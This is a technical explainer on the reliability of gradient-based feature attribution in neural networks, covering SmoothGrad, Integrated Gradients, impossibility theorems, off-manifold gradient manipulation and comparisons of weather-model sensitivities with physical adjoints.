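Deep ReLU networks can have similarly erratic slopes. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of networks with one input feature and 200 units in each hidden layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Nearby inputs had similar gradients when the network had a single hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

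A path from a feature to the output contributes to the gradient only if every unit on it is active. Suppose that half of the units in each layer are active at one input, half at another, and a quarter at both. Then only half of the units active at the first input are also active at the second, so each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. After L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

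Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and recombine it with the signal afterwards. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that with skip connections and batch normalization, a standard rescaling step, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, they predict a correlation of 0.7 if each layer's contribution is scaled down to a tenth, and 0.1 if it is not.

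These results are for untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The calculation also assumes that the two inputs share only a quarter of their units, whereas inputs that are close enough together activate exactly the same units and have identical gradients.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) took a photograph that the trained image classifier Inception-v3 recognised correctly and gradually changed it by a random amount too small for a person to see. The classification stayed correct, but the sensitivities to one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly compared with the largest sensitivity in the image. This shows that the problem can occur in a trained network, but one pixel in one picture doesn't show how common it is.

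Imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter an explanation, and researchers still regard this problem as unsolved. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes it to irregular gradients and notes that standard training does nothing to keep input gradients smooth.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad as a remedy. It makes n copies of the input, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, computes the gradient at each copy and averages the results. As n grows, the average approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, whose output at any input x is the original network's average output over noisy copies of x.

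For 0.01 sin(1000x), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes this blurred gradient practically zero, the right answer for a large change. But an average over 50 copies will typically still be off by about 1, because the slopes at the copies vary between −10 and 10, with a standard deviation of about 7. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad's error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many copies.

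Blurring helps much less with saturation. In the example f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a copy has a non-zero slope only if the noise moves it below 1. If x ranges from 0 to 2 and σ is 20% of that range, about 0.6% of the copies fall below 1, so the average slope is 0.006. A much larger σ would move more copies below 1, but the result would describe inputs very unlike the original.

The user must also choose the noise scale, with little to base the choice on. Smilkov and colleagues recommended 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged this by looking at the heatmaps, and noted that the best setting varied from image to image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies and noise of 5–20%.

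A cleaner heatmap is not necessarily more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide their importance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* likewise leaves open whether the scatter comes from the model or from the method. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images made the heatmaps sharper, but this produces a different network, so it can't explain one already in use.

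The noise can also push features outside their valid range, for instance by raising a white pixel above the maximum brightness. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these invalid inputs add their own noise to the heatmap, and estimates its share at up to 12.6%.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues took a different approach. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and collects the gradient along the way. The attribution of feature i is

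IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the change in the feature. For f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the point on the line is 2α. The slope is 1 until α = ½ and 0 after that, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

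Take f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where both features equal α. The slope for each feature is 1 until their sum reaches 1 at α = ½, and 0 after that, so each has an average slope of ½ and an attribution of 0.5. Single-feature interventions miss both features, because setting either one alone to 0 leaves f at 1. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem here by moving both features together.

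The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the analyst can check the calculation by comparing their sum with this difference. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. For the function 0.01 sin(1000x) at x = 1, 50 points give an attribution of 0.084, ten times the correct 0.008.

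As with any attribution, the result depends on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1.5 gives an attribution of 0 because the output is constant between 1.5 and 2. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes the same point about ReLU networks and adds that smoother activation functions can produce paths with uniformly tiny gradients. Zero is the correct attribution when the output is the same at both ends of a one-feature path, but it doesn't show how the output behaves beyond those endpoints.

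The attribution also depends on the path. In the redundancy example, whichever feature is raised from 0 to 1 first gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. But averaging over all the orders, as Shapley values do, also treats such features equally and can give a different answer. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while averaging over both orders gives 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one method over the other "somewhat subjective".

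A straight line between two inputs may also pass through inputs that make no sense. Higgs and colleagues warn that the path between two realistic states of the atmosphere can cross states with no physical meaning, where the network's slopes may be unrealistic. For example, the midpoint between a map with a storm over Ireland and a map with a storm over Norway is a map with two half-strength storms.

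### How much of the path is flat

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured saturation in three image classifiers. For each of 2,500 photographs, they tracked the correct class's logit along the line from a grey image to the photograph and found the point where it had made 90% of its total change. They then split each attribution at that point and compared the sizes of the two parts.

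| Network | Share of the path needed for 90% of the change | Size of the later part relative to the earlier part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 |

In Inception-v3, the last 72% of the path contributed only a tenth of the change in the logit but most of the attribution. The gradients there were smaller than on the steep part but far from zero, and they added up over a long distance. The simple account of saturation, in which the gradient vanishes, does not fit these networks.

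Features can receive large attributions even when the output is almost constant, because the attributions can cancel. Take f = 0.001 sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The two features are equal all along the line between these points, so the output is always 0 there. The slopes along the line are 10 and −10, so the attributions are also 10 and −10. They pass the completeness check because they add up to the correct total of 0, although no change to these features can move the output by more than 0.002.

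Miglani and colleagues also tested which part of the attribution was more useful. They blanked out pixels from the highest-ranked down in one run and from the lowest-ranked up in another, then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the steep part scored 0.28, the flat part 0.16 and the full attribution 0.25. The steep part also scored highest on the other two networks, and its attributions changed less when the image changed slightly. This supports their advice to plot the output along the path before trusting the full attribution, and to compare it with one that stops at 90% of the output change.

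These three networks date from 2014 and 2015, so the percentages may be different for current ones. Two later papers also report flat stretches. *IG2* (2024) plots the predicted probability along the path for two image datasets and one dataset of short questions, and finds that straight paths tend to cross flat regions and collect noise there. *EAP-GP* (2025) describes the same problem inside language models. Both replace the straight line with a path that follows the model's gradients, while *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* keeps a path but gives its noisier parts less weight. Each of these is another choice that can alter the ranking. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask researchers to report the baseline, the path and any noise distribution along with their attributions.

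### Changing the feature and running the network again

The most direct way to find the effect of a large change in a feature is to make the change and measure the difference in the network's output, which is a finite difference with a large step. The analyst has to choose the feature's replacement value. Running the network at 20 values of the feature instead of one also shows where the output is flat and where it is steep.

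The table compares the methods on the three examples. SmoothGrad uses noise of 20% of each feature's range, which is 0 to 2 in the saturation example and 0 to 1 in the others. The bottom row gives the change in output when all the features move from zero to their actual values.

| Method | Computation per input | New choice | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | 0.01 sin(1000x) at 1 |
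|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 backward pass | None | 0 | 0 and 0 | 5.6 |
| SmoothGrad, with unlimited copies | About 50 passes in practice | Noise scale | 0.006 | 0.0002 each | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 passes | Baseline and path | 1 | 0.5 each | 0.008 |
| Setting one feature to zero | 1 run per feature | Replacement value | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.008 |
| Actual change | | | 1 | 1 | 0.008 |

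Integrated Gradients is the only method here that handles saturation, redundancy and noise correctly. For a table with a few dozen columns, though, finite differences are easier to interpret, and changing a few features together can test for suspected redundancy. Images usually have too many features to run the network once for each, so Integrated Gradients or changes to whole patches are more practical.

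### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Integrated Gradients is worse than the plain gradient for answering some questions.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own term. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls.

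The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The family of possible networks is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way inside that range and follow straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition if the behaviours themselves consist of straight pieces.

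Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the attribution has a guaranteed detection rate higher than its worst-case false alarm rate, so none is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

An attribution that satisfies completeness need not show whether a function rises or falls near the input. Let f and h be functions of one feature, with the input at x = 1, the baseline at 0, and local behaviour measured within δ = 0.1 of the input. The first function is f = x. The second, h, rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then follows h = 2 − x. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases, although f rises near x = 1 and h falls. Changing a function outside the local range can combine any local behaviour with any attribution. If the attribution method is also linear, the same construction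 works for functions of several features, one feature at a time.

An attribution of 1 is correct for both functions because it accounts for how the output came to differ from the baseline. The theorem shows that this attribution cannot be used to predict the effect of a slight change in the feature, for example when advising a loan applicant whether to raise or lower that feature. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect it.

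The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In the example it correctly gives 1 for f and −1 for h. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient can show whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature, while complete and linear methods can fail at this however small the change is. The gradient can also fail for large changes, and how small the change must be depends on the network. At x = 2, for instance, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has the same zero gradient as a constant function, and they differ only for changes larger than 1.

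A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they asked whether raising the feature increased the output on average and whether the output was unusually responsive to it. They found the true answers by running the network at 20 values of the feature.

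SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result counts against saliency maps, although the tests changed only ten pixels per picture, one at a time, and a good classifier should mostly ignore such small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the network enough times to answer it. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in the feature can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this after five random trials for a single feature. For ten features changing together, they calculate that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially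 with the number of features, so this approach works for a few suspected features but not for a whole image.

### Giving up completeness

Later researchers have tried to avoid the theorem by dropping its conditions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual conditions are too restrictive. They show that any method that is complete, linear and gives zero to features the function never uses must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method's attributions also change little when the function changes little, the remainder is small for functions with little curvature. Shapley values with a fixed baseline have this stability, but Integrated Gradients does not, as the example with attributions of 10 and −10 shows.

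They keep only linearity. Their method breaks the function into small blocks, assigns an attribution to each block and adds these up. In one version, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature stays at its current value and all the others vary uniformly. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with features between 0 and 1, this average is 1 at x₁ = 1 and 0.5 at x₁ = 0, so the method detects the influence of x₁ even though x₂ can replace it. However, the attribution describes an average over many inputs, including combinations that may never occur, rather than the specific input being explained.

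*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking directly. The paper applies the method to components inside language models, but the idea is general. Each component gets a score. At every training step, the method picks a random number k, largely preserves the k components with the highest scores, and replaces most of the signal in the others with values from a different input. It then adjusts the scores to keep the model's original output. Because it replaces many components at once, it can in principle detect when either of two components can make up for the loss of the other.

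Arora and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply to their method, since it produces only an ordering and optimises the task that the user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its ranking can still be poor if the task or the replacement values are badly chosen. The method also still uses gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that its first training step amounts to a version of gradient times input, and that averaging this step over the random choices of k gives a version of Integrated Gradients.

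## Networks that predict alike but have different gradients

Ordinary training penalizes errors in a network's outputs but not in its gradients with respect to the input features. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction for every realistic input, yet gradient-based sensitivity analysis can rank their features in different orders.

### Directions the data never take

Suppose two columns in a table are always equal, so that x₂ = x₁ for every customer, and compare

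f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 100(x₂ − x₁)

The bracket is zero for every customer, so no test on real customers could distinguish the two functions. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (−99, 100). By gradient size, x₁ ranks above x₂ in the first function, where x₂ has no effect. In the second, x₂ ranks slightly above x₁, and the gradient for x₁ changes from positive to negative.

Both gradients are correct. At the artificial input (1, 1.1), f returns 1 and g returns 11, exactly as the gradients predict. But the gradient of g does not describe how g behaves on data from real customers, for whom its output is x₁.

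The line x₂ = x₁ is a small example of a data manifold, the part of the input space where realistic inputs lie. Photographs form a larger one, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. At any point on the manifold, the gradient has one part along the manifold and one perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold gives the change in output between neighbouring realistic inputs, so networks that agree on the manifold must share it. In the example, raising both features by 0.1 raises both f and g by 0.1. The data do not constrain the perpendicular part.

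Real columns are rarely identical, and even small differences between them limit how much the slopes can vary. If x₂ − x₁ has a standard deviation of 0.01, the outputs of f and g typically differ by about 1, which a test would easily detect. But with a slope of 5 instead of 100, the outputs would differ by only about 0.05. The narrower the data are in some direction, the more the slope in that direction can vary without affecting accuracy.

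Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this formally in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Suppose the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space. Then for any classifier and any target heatmap, another classifier exists that gives identical outputs everywhere on the surface but has a gradient close to the target. If all entries of the gradients and the target lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. The proof constructs the new classifier by keeping the original's d slopes along the surface and replacing all the others.

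That bound is weak for a heatmap that highlights only a few pixels. If d/D is 1%, the bound allows a mean squared difference of up to 0.01. A target with a value of 0.5 on 1% of the pixels and zero elsewhere has a mean square of only 0.0025, so even a blank heatmap would satisfy the bound. The theorem is most informative about targets that spread over much of the image.

### Adding the same function to every logit

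Classifiers that predict alike can have different logit gradients for a second reason, which does not depend on where the data lie. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding any function h(x) to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, but adds the gradient of h to each logit's gradient.

Adding 50x₂ to every logit raises each logit's sensitivity to x₂ by 50. This can put x₂ first in a ranking even if x₂ has no influence on the probabilities.

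Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless. The loss, the log-odds and the difference between two logits avoid this problem, but their gradients can still vary with the network's behavior off the data manifold, even when its predictions on the data stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the loss can change its gradient greatly while hardly changing its value.

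If logit gradients can be almost anything, why do saliency maps so often resemble the object in the picture? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit density model, a description of which inputs are common in each class. Let fᵢ be the logit for class i, and define

p(x, i) = e^(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where the constant Z makes the total probability 1. Working out the probability of each class from this formula gives back the ordinary softmax. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of fᵢ is also the gradient of log p(x | i), the log-density of inputs within class i. On this reading, the gradient of the dog logit shows how to make the picture more typical of dog pictures, which can differ from how to make it look more like a dog than a wolf. Adding h to all the logits changes how common the model takes an input to be, but leaves the choice between classes alone.

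Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network normally, one with score matching, which pushes the logit gradients towards those of the real density, one with a penalty that worsened this match, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by starting from random inputs and following each network's logit gradient uphill, and checked whether a separately trained classifier assigned them to the intended class.

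| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Worsened match | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The networks with better generated images also had clearer saliency maps. More surprisingly, their gradients were better than the standard network's own gradients at finding pixels the standard network did not need. A saliency map can evidently look good, and even pass a deletion test, because it reflects the structure of the photographs.

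The experiment is less conclusive about the cause. The gradient penalty is not designed to model the density, yet it beat score matching at generating recognisable images, so smoother gradients might explain much of the improvement. The networks also differed in accuracy by up to six percentage points. The logit shift follows directly from the softmax formula and needs no experimental support.

### Deliberate manipulation

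Around 2019 and 2020, several groups showed that someone who wanted to mislead an auditor could exploit these freedoms.

According to Anders and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that, without changing the network, a tiny change to an input could alter its explanation while the output stayed about the same. This is possible wherever the output's slope changes quickly. For example, moving x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the slope of 0.01 sin(1000x) from 10 to about −10, while the output is about 0 at both points.

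Heo and colleagues (2019) changed the network instead. They retrained image classifiers so that their heatmaps highlighted different places in every image, while accuracy fell only very slightly.

Anders and colleagues give an example of how a bank could hide discrimination. Its loan classifier uses gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income on a similar scale. The logit is 0.9 times gender plus 0.1 times income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for tax paid, which is always 40% of income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the logit. This term is zero for every applicant, so every decision stays the same. But the sensitivities to gender, income and tax change from 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, which moves gender from first to last when the features are ranked by magnitude.

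An auditor who tested gender directly would still find that the bank uses it, because switching gender from −1 to 1 raises the logit by 1.8 in both versions. The ranking obscures this because it compares gender with two columns whose very large effects cancel for every real applicant.

With a neural network and a curved manifold, there is usually no such formula to add. Anders and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the original network's outputs and to give explanations that matched a chosen target. They report that the second network kept approximately the same outputs and closely reproduced the target on both training and test data.

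In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) similarly changed the gradients of language classifiers without affecting their predictions. They merged the original network with a second one, called a Facade model, whose gradients overwhelmed the original's. They could train the Facade to put its largest gradients on stop words, common words such as "the" and "of" that are usually of little help in finding the answer. The method worked for text classification, for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It made saliency maps misleading, as well as the results of methods that use gradients to choose which words to delete or replace.

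These classifiers are small by current standards, but the algebra holds for networks of any size. A gradient ranking from someone with a reason to hide something is therefore poor evidence of which features the network uses, even if the network is accurate.

#### Projecting the gradient onto the data

As a defence, Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data manifold. In the first example, the manifold runs in the direction (1, 1), and projecting either (1, 0) or (−99, 100) onto it gives (0.5, 0.5). In the bank's case, both versions of the classifier give about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax after projection, so gender ranks first again. Projected explanations were also much more robust in their experiments.

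To compute the projection, the analyst has to estimate the manifold from data, which is hard for photographs. The result also depends on the features' units, because changing a unit changes which directions are perpendicular. If someone records x₂ in a unit ten times smaller, so that x₂ = 10x₁, the projected gradient of f becomes about (0.01, 0.10). Multiplying by the standard deviations then gives x₂ a hundred times the score of x₁, although the two scores were equal before the change of unit.

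The projected gradient measures how the output varies among realistic inputs, not which columns the network uses. It divides the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ in the original units, although f never uses x₂ and a bank could stop collecting it without changing f's predictions. Finding which columns a network uses requires the full gradient or an intervention on each column.

#### Rewriting the weights

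Networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, even if their weights differ. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged at every input, so the sensitivities are unchanged.

Derivatives with respect to the weights can differ between networks that make identical predictions. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the weights of attention heads, the components of a language network that move information between words. The network's predictions did not change, but a ranking of the heads by the size of their weight gradients did. Kim then used the rankings from two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier to choose two sets of 22 heads to remove, which differed in four heads. One pruned network reached 94.8% accuracy and the other 50.9%, close to chance.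 Rescaling a unit also changes derivatives with respect to internal activations, so rankings based on those call for the same caution.

### Does an accurate network have accurate derivatives?

In their article on NeuralSens, Pizarroso and colleagues state that a network with sufficiently precise predictions will have the same derivatives whatever its structure and training conditions, and they credit the point to Beck (2018). In *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks*, Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues start from a similar premise, that if a network accurately imitates part of a weather model, differentiating the network should supply the derivatives that forecasters need.

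This is false as a general rule, since f and g above both predict perfectly but have different gradients. A weaker version is true, and it shows what else the rule needs.

Suppose two smooth functions never differ by more than ε over some range of one feature, and the difference between their slopes changes at a rate of at most K. If the slopes differ by s at some point, a step of length t must change the gap between the outputs by at least st − ½Kt². But the gap can change by no more than 2ε, so

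s ≤ 2ε/t + ½Kt

Choosing t = 2√(ε/K) gives the tightest limit, s ≤ 2√(εK). If the outputs agree to within 0.0001, the slopes agree to within 0.02 when K = 1 and to within 0.2 when K = 100. Because of the square root, the outputs must agree a hundred times more closely to guarantee that the slopes agree ten times more closely.

The argument also requires the two functions to agree at inputs where one feature has moved by t and the others have not. When the data lie on the line x₂ = x₁, they include no such inputs, so accuracy on the data does not constrain the individual slopes. In ReLU networks, the slopes also jump at kinks, so K has no finite value.

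The claim is therefore reasonable when the data come from a smooth function of a few independent features with little noise. In the NeuralSens article, 50 networks trained on such data had nearly the same summary statistics. The claim is a poor assumption for photographs, weather maps or any table with nearly duplicate columns.

### Training again from different starting weights

A network's undetermined slopes can vary even without manipulation, because networks start from random weights and some of that randomness can survive training.

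Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns to predict x₁ from data in which x₂ = x₁. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, because the two features always have the same value. The sum of the weights moves to 1, which makes the predictions accurate, but the difference between them stays where it started. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while starting weights of −0.2 and 0.4 end at 0.2 and 0.8. Both models predict perfectly on such data, but ranking the features by gradient gives opposite orders.

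The same thing happens in the first layer of a deeper network. Training does not change the difference between each hidden unit's weights on x₁ and x₂, so part of the gradient still depends on the random starting weights. These are usually small, so a gradient as extreme as (−99, 100) is unlikely without deliberate manipulation. But a modest difference is enough to reorder features with similar scores.

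Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks the weights, removes the leftover difference and brings both weights close to 0.5. This makes the ranking reproducible, but the reproducibility comes from the shrinking rather than the data. Agreement between training runs is therefore weaker evidence for a ranking than it looks, since all the runs may share the same bias.

Disagreement is more informative, because if several networks with the same accuracy rank a feature very differently, accuracy alone cannot justify any one of those rankings as a description of the data. The earlier training runs from the NeuralSens article and Steppe gave mixed results. The effect of the random start alone on rankings probably differs a great deal between datasets, so it is worth training at least a few networks before relying on one.

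### The Lorenz-63 test

To find out whether a network has learned the right derivatives, researchers need a problem where they know them. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, whose three features follow

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The network had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units. It was trained on one long simulated trajectory to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts had a typical error of 0.67% after normalisation.

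The correct derivatives come from a tangent-linear model, which differentiates the equations and does not depend on the network. For example, a small deviation in x grows at the rate 10(δy − δx), where δx and δy are the deviations in x and y. Following a small deviation in each feature through 25 steps of 0.01 gives nine derivatives at each point, one for each pair of input and output.

Higgs and colleagues also built reference attributions. They multiplied the true derivatives by the state to get a counterpart to gradient times input, and added up the derivatives along a path to get a counterpart to Integrated Gradients. They then scored the network's sensitivities and attributions at 500 points, checking the signs, the most influential feature, the order of the features and the sizes.

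Each family of methods agreed best with the reference built for it. The signs agreed 90% to 100% of the time with the family's own reference and 65% to 76% of the time with another family's. The difference between families was clearer in the sizes. Excluding one unusual attribution rule, the sizes had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the family's own reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with another family's.

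The near-zero signed correlation reported earlier between sensitivities and gradient times input fits this pattern. These are two different quantities computed from the same network, so the lack of correlation is not evidence that the network's derivatives are wrong.

Comparing the derivatives point by point gives evidence that some were wrong. Near the unstable centre of the butterfly, the network's derivatives pointed in nearly the right direction. On the lobes, where trajectories are stable, they often agreed less well with the equations, even though the forecast errors were smaller there than near the centre.

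Higgs and colleagues attribute this to differences in how errors grow. Small differences stay small on the lobes, so a network can have many wrong slopes there and still forecast well, but wrong slopes near the centre quickly cause large errors, so training is more likely to correct them.

The way they measured error may explain part of the result. They compared the directions of the true and learned derivatives and plotted the error against how unevenly the system stretches small deviations. Where one direction stretches far more than the others, a network can score well by getting only that direction right. This directional error fell as the stretching became more uneven, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80 for six of the seven methods against their matching references. Forecast error rose weakly, with a correlation of 0.23.

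The data manifold may also contribute. The Lorenz equations shrink any small volume of states to about 3% of its size in 0.25 time units, so the trajectories settle onto a very thin set of sheets. Even 200,000 time steps of training data therefore contain little information about slopes across the sheets.

### Four accurate models of the same fluid

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, ran a similar test on a larger system. They simulated a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm plumes rise and cool ones sink. They trained four networks with different architectures on the same 50 simulations, using the same loss, optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

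All four forecast well, and their average relative error on 20 new simulations stayed below about 12% for 100 steps. Chen and colleagues then computed how the mean temperature in a small region at step 20 depended on the earlier temperatures and velocities, and compared the results with those from an adjoint of the simulation itself. The table orders the networks by forecast accuracy. A cosine similarity of 1 means the learned sensitivities have exactly the right pattern, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

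| Network | Forecast accuracy | Cosine similarity to the true sensitivities | Relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | Best | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | Second | 0.3 | About 2 |
| AFNO | Third | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | Fourth | 0.3 | About 2 |

Three of the four networks had sensitivity maps with a relative error above 1, which is the error a map of zeros would have. The Swin Transformer forecast almost as well as the best network over the 20 steps, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the weakest forecaster. The Swin Transformer's sensitivities formed scattered patches of both signs, while the true sensitivities formed one continuous band upstream of the target.

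When Chen and colleagues made small changes to the starting state, each network responded much as its own gradient predicted. The gradients were therefore calculated correctly, but the networks had learned to respond differently from the fluid. The errors in the sensitivities carried over to the networks' estimates of how uncertainty in the starting state spreads.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two unrelated weather models, since the networks and the adjoint describe the same simulation on the same grid. It does not isolate the cause, because the architectures may also differ in size, smoothness and ease of training. Chen and colleagues treat their explanations of the ranking as hypotheses.

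### Weather models against physical models

Real weather has no exact equations to differentiate, so researchers compare a network's sensitivities with those of a conventional model. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, describe an early version of the GraphCast comparison that Tian and colleagues published in 2026. They first checked the derivatives by computing the same quantity in two ways. The results agreed to 15 digits, so any strange pattern had to come from the network.

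They then chose a point in the core of a jet stream and asked how its temperature depended on the state of the atmosphere six hours earlier. Air moving at 50 metres per second travels about 1,100 kilometres in that time, so most of the influence should come from upstream. The conventional model, MPAS-A, showed this pattern, but GraphCast's temperature sensitivity was zero everywhere except at the point itself. GraphCast's wind sensitivities extended upstream and looked similar to MPAS-A's, though noisier.

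The spike is probably there because GraphCast predicts the change in the weather and adds it to the current state. The old temperature at a point therefore enters the new temperature with a slope of 1, which remains unless the learned change cancels it. Neighbouring temperatures are so similar that the network can forecast well without cancelling it.

The tenfold excess in GraphCast's sensitivities to moisture is the least reliable part of the comparison. The adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out processes such as convection and radiation, while GraphCast's derivatives include whatever it has learned about them, so some of the excess could be real. NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional model of air flow with learned components, showed sensible upstream patterns but also noise at several heights, particularly in temperature.

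Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different network, SFNO. They examined how the average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay during cyclone Xynthia depended on the weather 36 hours earlier. SFNO's sensitivities to moisture, temperature and wind had nearly the same shapes as those from a physical model's adjoint, but were smoother and generally had lower peaks.

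The researchers also tested the gradient by changing the starting weather. Small changes in the direction of the gradient strengthened the predicted winds, and the opposite changes weakened them by a similar amount. The same changes had almost no effect in places with low sensitivity.

Even here there were discrepancies, such as SFNO's sensitivity to conditions high in the atmosphere that have no known connection with the winds below. SFNO also depended heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces, which partly masked the influence of the other features. Geopotential is closely tied to temperature and wind, so this could be another case where networks divide their slopes differently among related features. Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison purely qualitative, because the two models use different variables, grids and starting data, and the detailed results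 cover a single storm.

The two studies are compatible. They examined different networks, and an average over a whole bay 36 hours ahead may hide noise that is obvious at a single point six hours ahead. Together with the convection experiment, they suggest that only some accurate networks learn realistic sensitivities, and that forecast scores are a poor way to identify them.

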